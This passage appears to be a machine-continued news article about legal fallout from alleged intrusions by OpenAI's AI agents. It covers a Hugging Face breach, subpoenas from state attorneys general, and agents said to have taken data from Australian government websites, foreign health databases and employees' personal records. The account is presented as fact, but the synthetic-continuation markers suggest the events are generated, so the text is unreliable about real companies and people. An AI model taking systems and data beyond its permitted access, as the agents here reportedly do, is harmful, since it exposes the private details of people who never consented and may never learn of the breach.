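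More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama has issued its own subpoena. Informative answers may take longer to get. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI has explained a good deal in a long technical report, but it chose what to include.

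Hugging Face detected its intruders, but other victims may not have noticed theirs. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents also took data from Australian government websites. Bonta's complaint alleges attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information.

A victim can't sue over a breach it doesn't know about, so none of the liability rules would help it. Senator Andy Kim warned at the September hearing that many incidents may never become public. OpenAI has since notified dozens more organisations of intrusions by its agents. According to California, the agents sometimes reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, so many of the people affected may never have heard of Hugging Face.
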